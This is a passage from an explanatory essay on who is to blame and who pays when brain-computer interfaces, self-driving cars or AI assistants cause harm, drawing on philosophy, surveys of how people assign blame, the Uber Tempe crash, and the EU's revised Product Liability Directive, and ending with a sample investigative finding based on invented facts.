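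They acknowledge that using the arm at all might look reckless, since Bob knows his control is imperfect. Their answer depends on whether he needs it. They compare Nina, who relies on a brain-controlled wheelchair in her everyday life, with Rick, who uses such devices for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk. They propose a "reasonable adjustment" for Nina, borrowing a term from British disability law. They would still hold her responsible if she ignored the chance of hitting someone, and would treat a deliberate crime like any other.

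This distinction works better for particular occasions than for people. Bob may need the arm to eat and dress, but he probably doesn't need it on during a quarrel, unless he couldn't leave the room or defend himself without it.

*Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises a question of fairness that bears on all these views. Two people might picture the same punch against their will, but only the one with the robotic arm breaks a jaw. He could deserve more blame and punishment because of something neither of them controlled. The two would be equally responsible under the theory in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, which bases responsibility mainly on intention rather than outcome.

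In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2018), which the research project INTERFACES summarises, Bublitz and colleagues argue that general principles of criminal and civil law, mostly from continental Europe, already cover most cases, and that users will usually be responsible even if the computer was controlling the harmful movement. A user can be negligent simply by using a machine that could foreseeably behave unpredictably. For compensation, they favour strict liability, under which Bob would pay for Alex's injury without anyone having to prove he was careless.

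The main strength of this approach is that Alex doesn't have to wait for anyone to settle what happened in Bob's mind. Many countries already treat dog owners this way, making them pay for bites they didn't expect. But the approach could also make a paralysed man pay for a manufacturer's error. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* describes a rival suggestion to treat unintended actions as flaws in the device. Bublitz and colleagues themselves suggest reconsidering negligence liability when the device restores a lost ability, which brings them closer to Rainey and colleagues.

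Criminal law raises a further difficulty because it often defines an act as a willed movement of the body. This definition, read literally, could excuse Bob even if he meant to break Alex's jaw. Rainey and colleagues call that result absurd and want a broader definition.

| View | If Bob meant to punch Alex | If he didn't | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | He is to blame, on most versions | Possibly nobody is | Whether anyone could have controlled or foreseen it |
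| Complex tool | He is to blame | He is to blame only if he was careless | How he used the arm |
| Reduced responsibility | He is to blame | He is less to blame than with an ordinary arm, especially if he needs this one | Control, foresight and need |
| Existing law | He is liable | He pays under strict liability, and commits a crime only if he was at fault in a way the offence covers | Whether the risk was foreseeable |

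Separating blame from compensation resolves much of the disagreement. Even if nobody deserves blame for the first punch, Bob or an insurer could still owe Alex money. Cases where nobody is to blame are likely to be rare in practice, because after one unexplained punch both Bob and the manufacturer can foresee another.

*Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports strong support in a German survey for holding users responsible. It also reports that users of brain interfaces tend to deny responsibility for harmful or unsuccessful actions, which fits the laboratory finding that people disown movements that turn out badly. Bob's denial is therefore weak evidence either way.

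### Who owns decoded speech

Suppose a man's speech interface says "I wish you'd stop coming" to his sister. He thought it for a moment, but he never meant to say it, and it isn't what he really feels. Maslen and Rainey would separate the question of whether he is responsible for producing the sentence from the question of whether he owns its content.

On their account, he owns the sentence if he would endorse it after reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. The sentence has to fit his values, desires and beliefs, or he has to be able to give other reasons for standing by it. Accurate decoding isn't enough, since the device voiced his passing thought exactly and he still rejects it. It isn't necessary either, because he could adopt a phrase that the language model had mostly predicted. If he knew the device sometimes voiced private thoughts and left it on anyway, he may be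 to blame for letting it speak, but not for the particular insult.

The legal scholar Nita Farahany sets a stricter condition for responsibility, arguing that praise and blame are misplaced if people don't identify with an action as their own. Maslen and Rainey reply that someone can knowingly control a device and still feel estranged from what it does. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* adds another complication for ownership, which is that the reasons for operating a device well can differ from the reasons for saying something. For example, a user might accept the output "I'm fine" because correcting it would take a minute.

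One practical problem with an endorsement test is that people can disown a sentence once it gets them into trouble. They may also endorse words they never planned, because people sometimes learn what they think by hearing themselves speak. Maslen and Rainey accept that important decisions need stricter checks than their definition requires. Before acting on "I want to stop treatment", a doctor could ask again on another day, wording the questions differently and switching off word suggestions.

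### How people divide blame between humans and machines

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how ordinary people judge crashes under shared control. Participants in the United States read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. They rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings gave such similar results that Awad and colleagues combined them.

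In one scenario, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into a pedestrian. People blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine backup that wrongly took over from a human received a blame rating of 84, and a human backup that wrongly took over from a machine received 87. The main driver was rated below 20 in both cases.

In the other scenario, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. This is close to a shared omission, and here the machine got off more lightly if its partner was human:

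| Main driver and backup | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 for each | |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 73 | 57 |
| Machine and machine | | 68 for the main driver, 69 for the backup |

A second study of 779 people found the same pattern. A machine scored 76 when driving alone, 60 with a human backup, and 49 as the backup to a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study of 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

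Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers fail, and suggest that national regulation may have to correct for this. The 67/33 split in *Benavides* is consistent with their concern, but one verdict can't confirm a general bias, and McGee had admitted that he wasn't watching the road. The effect might also be modest in court. If a jury converted the scores in the table directly into percentages of responsibility, the machine's lower score would shift only about four to six percentage points onto the human. Jurors also hear experts and deliberate, unlike people answering an online survey.

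Later research is mixed. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, cite a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. They also cite evidence that people still assign some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expect those occupants to foresee the danger.

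A survey asked 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash in ordinary driving, 21 held the crew most responsible, and 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For emergency driving, the figures were 19 and 9. In both cases, most respondents were willing to blame colleagues who weren't driving, though the sample is small and they may have been expressing a sense of professional duty more than a view about who could have prevented the crash.

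The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why the idea has been influential. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. It also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's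 poor safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She neglected the one task she had, so she was not innocent. But her case shows how a prosecution can focus on the last person able to act and leave out the earlier decisions that made her attention so important. An investigator can guard against this by listing what each party could have done to prevent the harm and when, going back to decisions made months before the crash.

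### When the evidence can't separate the causes

Most US states use comparative fault, under which a court gives each party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose Alex's injury costs $100,000 and a jury finds Bob 70 per cent responsible and the arm's manufacturer 30 per cent. If each pays only its own share, as in *Benavides*, the manufacturer owes $30,000, and Alex loses the other $70,000 if Bob has no money. Some states would let Alex collect the full amount from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover Bob's share from him. If Alex was partly at fault, perhaps for grabbing the arm, his compensation normally falls. In a few states, such as Maryland, he could receive nothing.

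Percentages don't help if nobody can tell whether Bob or the decoder caused the punch. As the person suing, Alex normally has to prove his case, so he loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. US courts have made exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. Alex could use this argument only if he first showed that both Bob and the manufacturer had been at fault.

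The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Like the previous directive, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it expressly includes software. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they still control the software.

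As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, someone in Alex's position still has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also sets out when a court must presume part of his case:

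| What Alex shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The arm was defective |
| The arm broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury | The arm was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury | The arm was defective |
| The arm was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
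| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about undisclosed evidence doesn't require bad faith, which Judge Bloom found lacking in *Benavides*. A manufacturer that never found a file like Tesla's snapshot could therefore face a presumption of defect even if its search had been honest but inadequate.

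None of the presumptions covers what Bob intended. A punch in the middle of an argument isn't an obvious malfunction if he may have meant it. A decoder that makes rare errors isn't necessarily defective either, because the legal test is whether it provides the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could rebut Alex's claim by showing that the recorded signal closely matched the signals from punches Bob had thrown on purpose. It couldn't do this without decoder records, so the directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep them.

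If Bob and a defect both contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes Alex full compensation. Only Alex's own fault can reduce it. On the same facts, a Florida court could leave Alex with 30 per cent of that compensation.

The directive has large gaps for AI assistants. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers injuries caused by an AI agent but not money the agent loses. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the office manager's firm couldn't claim under it for the deleted contract. The firm would have to rely on its agreement with the provider or on ordinary negligence law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament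 were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

The new rules will also take time to reach many victims. They cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so an arm already in use stays under the old rules. Each member state has to pass its own law, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company.

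### A model finding

Courts, regulators and manufacturers can all use the same investigation if it reports each finding separately from its confidence and its missing evidence. The facts below are invented, and the confidence figures are the investigator's judgements. A report on Bob's arm might read:

**The event.** At 19:42:10 the user's robotic arm extended and struck a man in the face, breaking his jaw.

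| Question | Finding | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved the arm? | The decoder issued a command to extend, and the motors carried it out | Over 99% | None that would change the finding |
| Did the user mean to strike? | Probably not. A witness saw him turning away as the arm moved, and the signal was weaker than in his deliberate movements | 70–85% | Raw neural signal, overwritten after ten minutes |
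| Did he picture a punch, or did the decoder mistake another signal? | Undetermined | None stated | Recordings of him imagining movements he didn't want to make |
| Would a different rule have prevented the blow? | Yes. The command lasted 0.12 seconds, and a rule requiring 0.2 seconds would have blocked it | Over 95% | Tests of how often that rule would block movements he wants |

These facts bear on responsibility, but the investigation makes no finding on who is to blame. The user needs the arm to eat and was having dinner when the argument began. He could have switched it off with a button on the shoulder. In March he had reported two unexplained movements to the manufacturer. In April the manufacturer told him the arm was safe to use, without having examined the arm's log. The user manual says the arm "moves only when you want it to".
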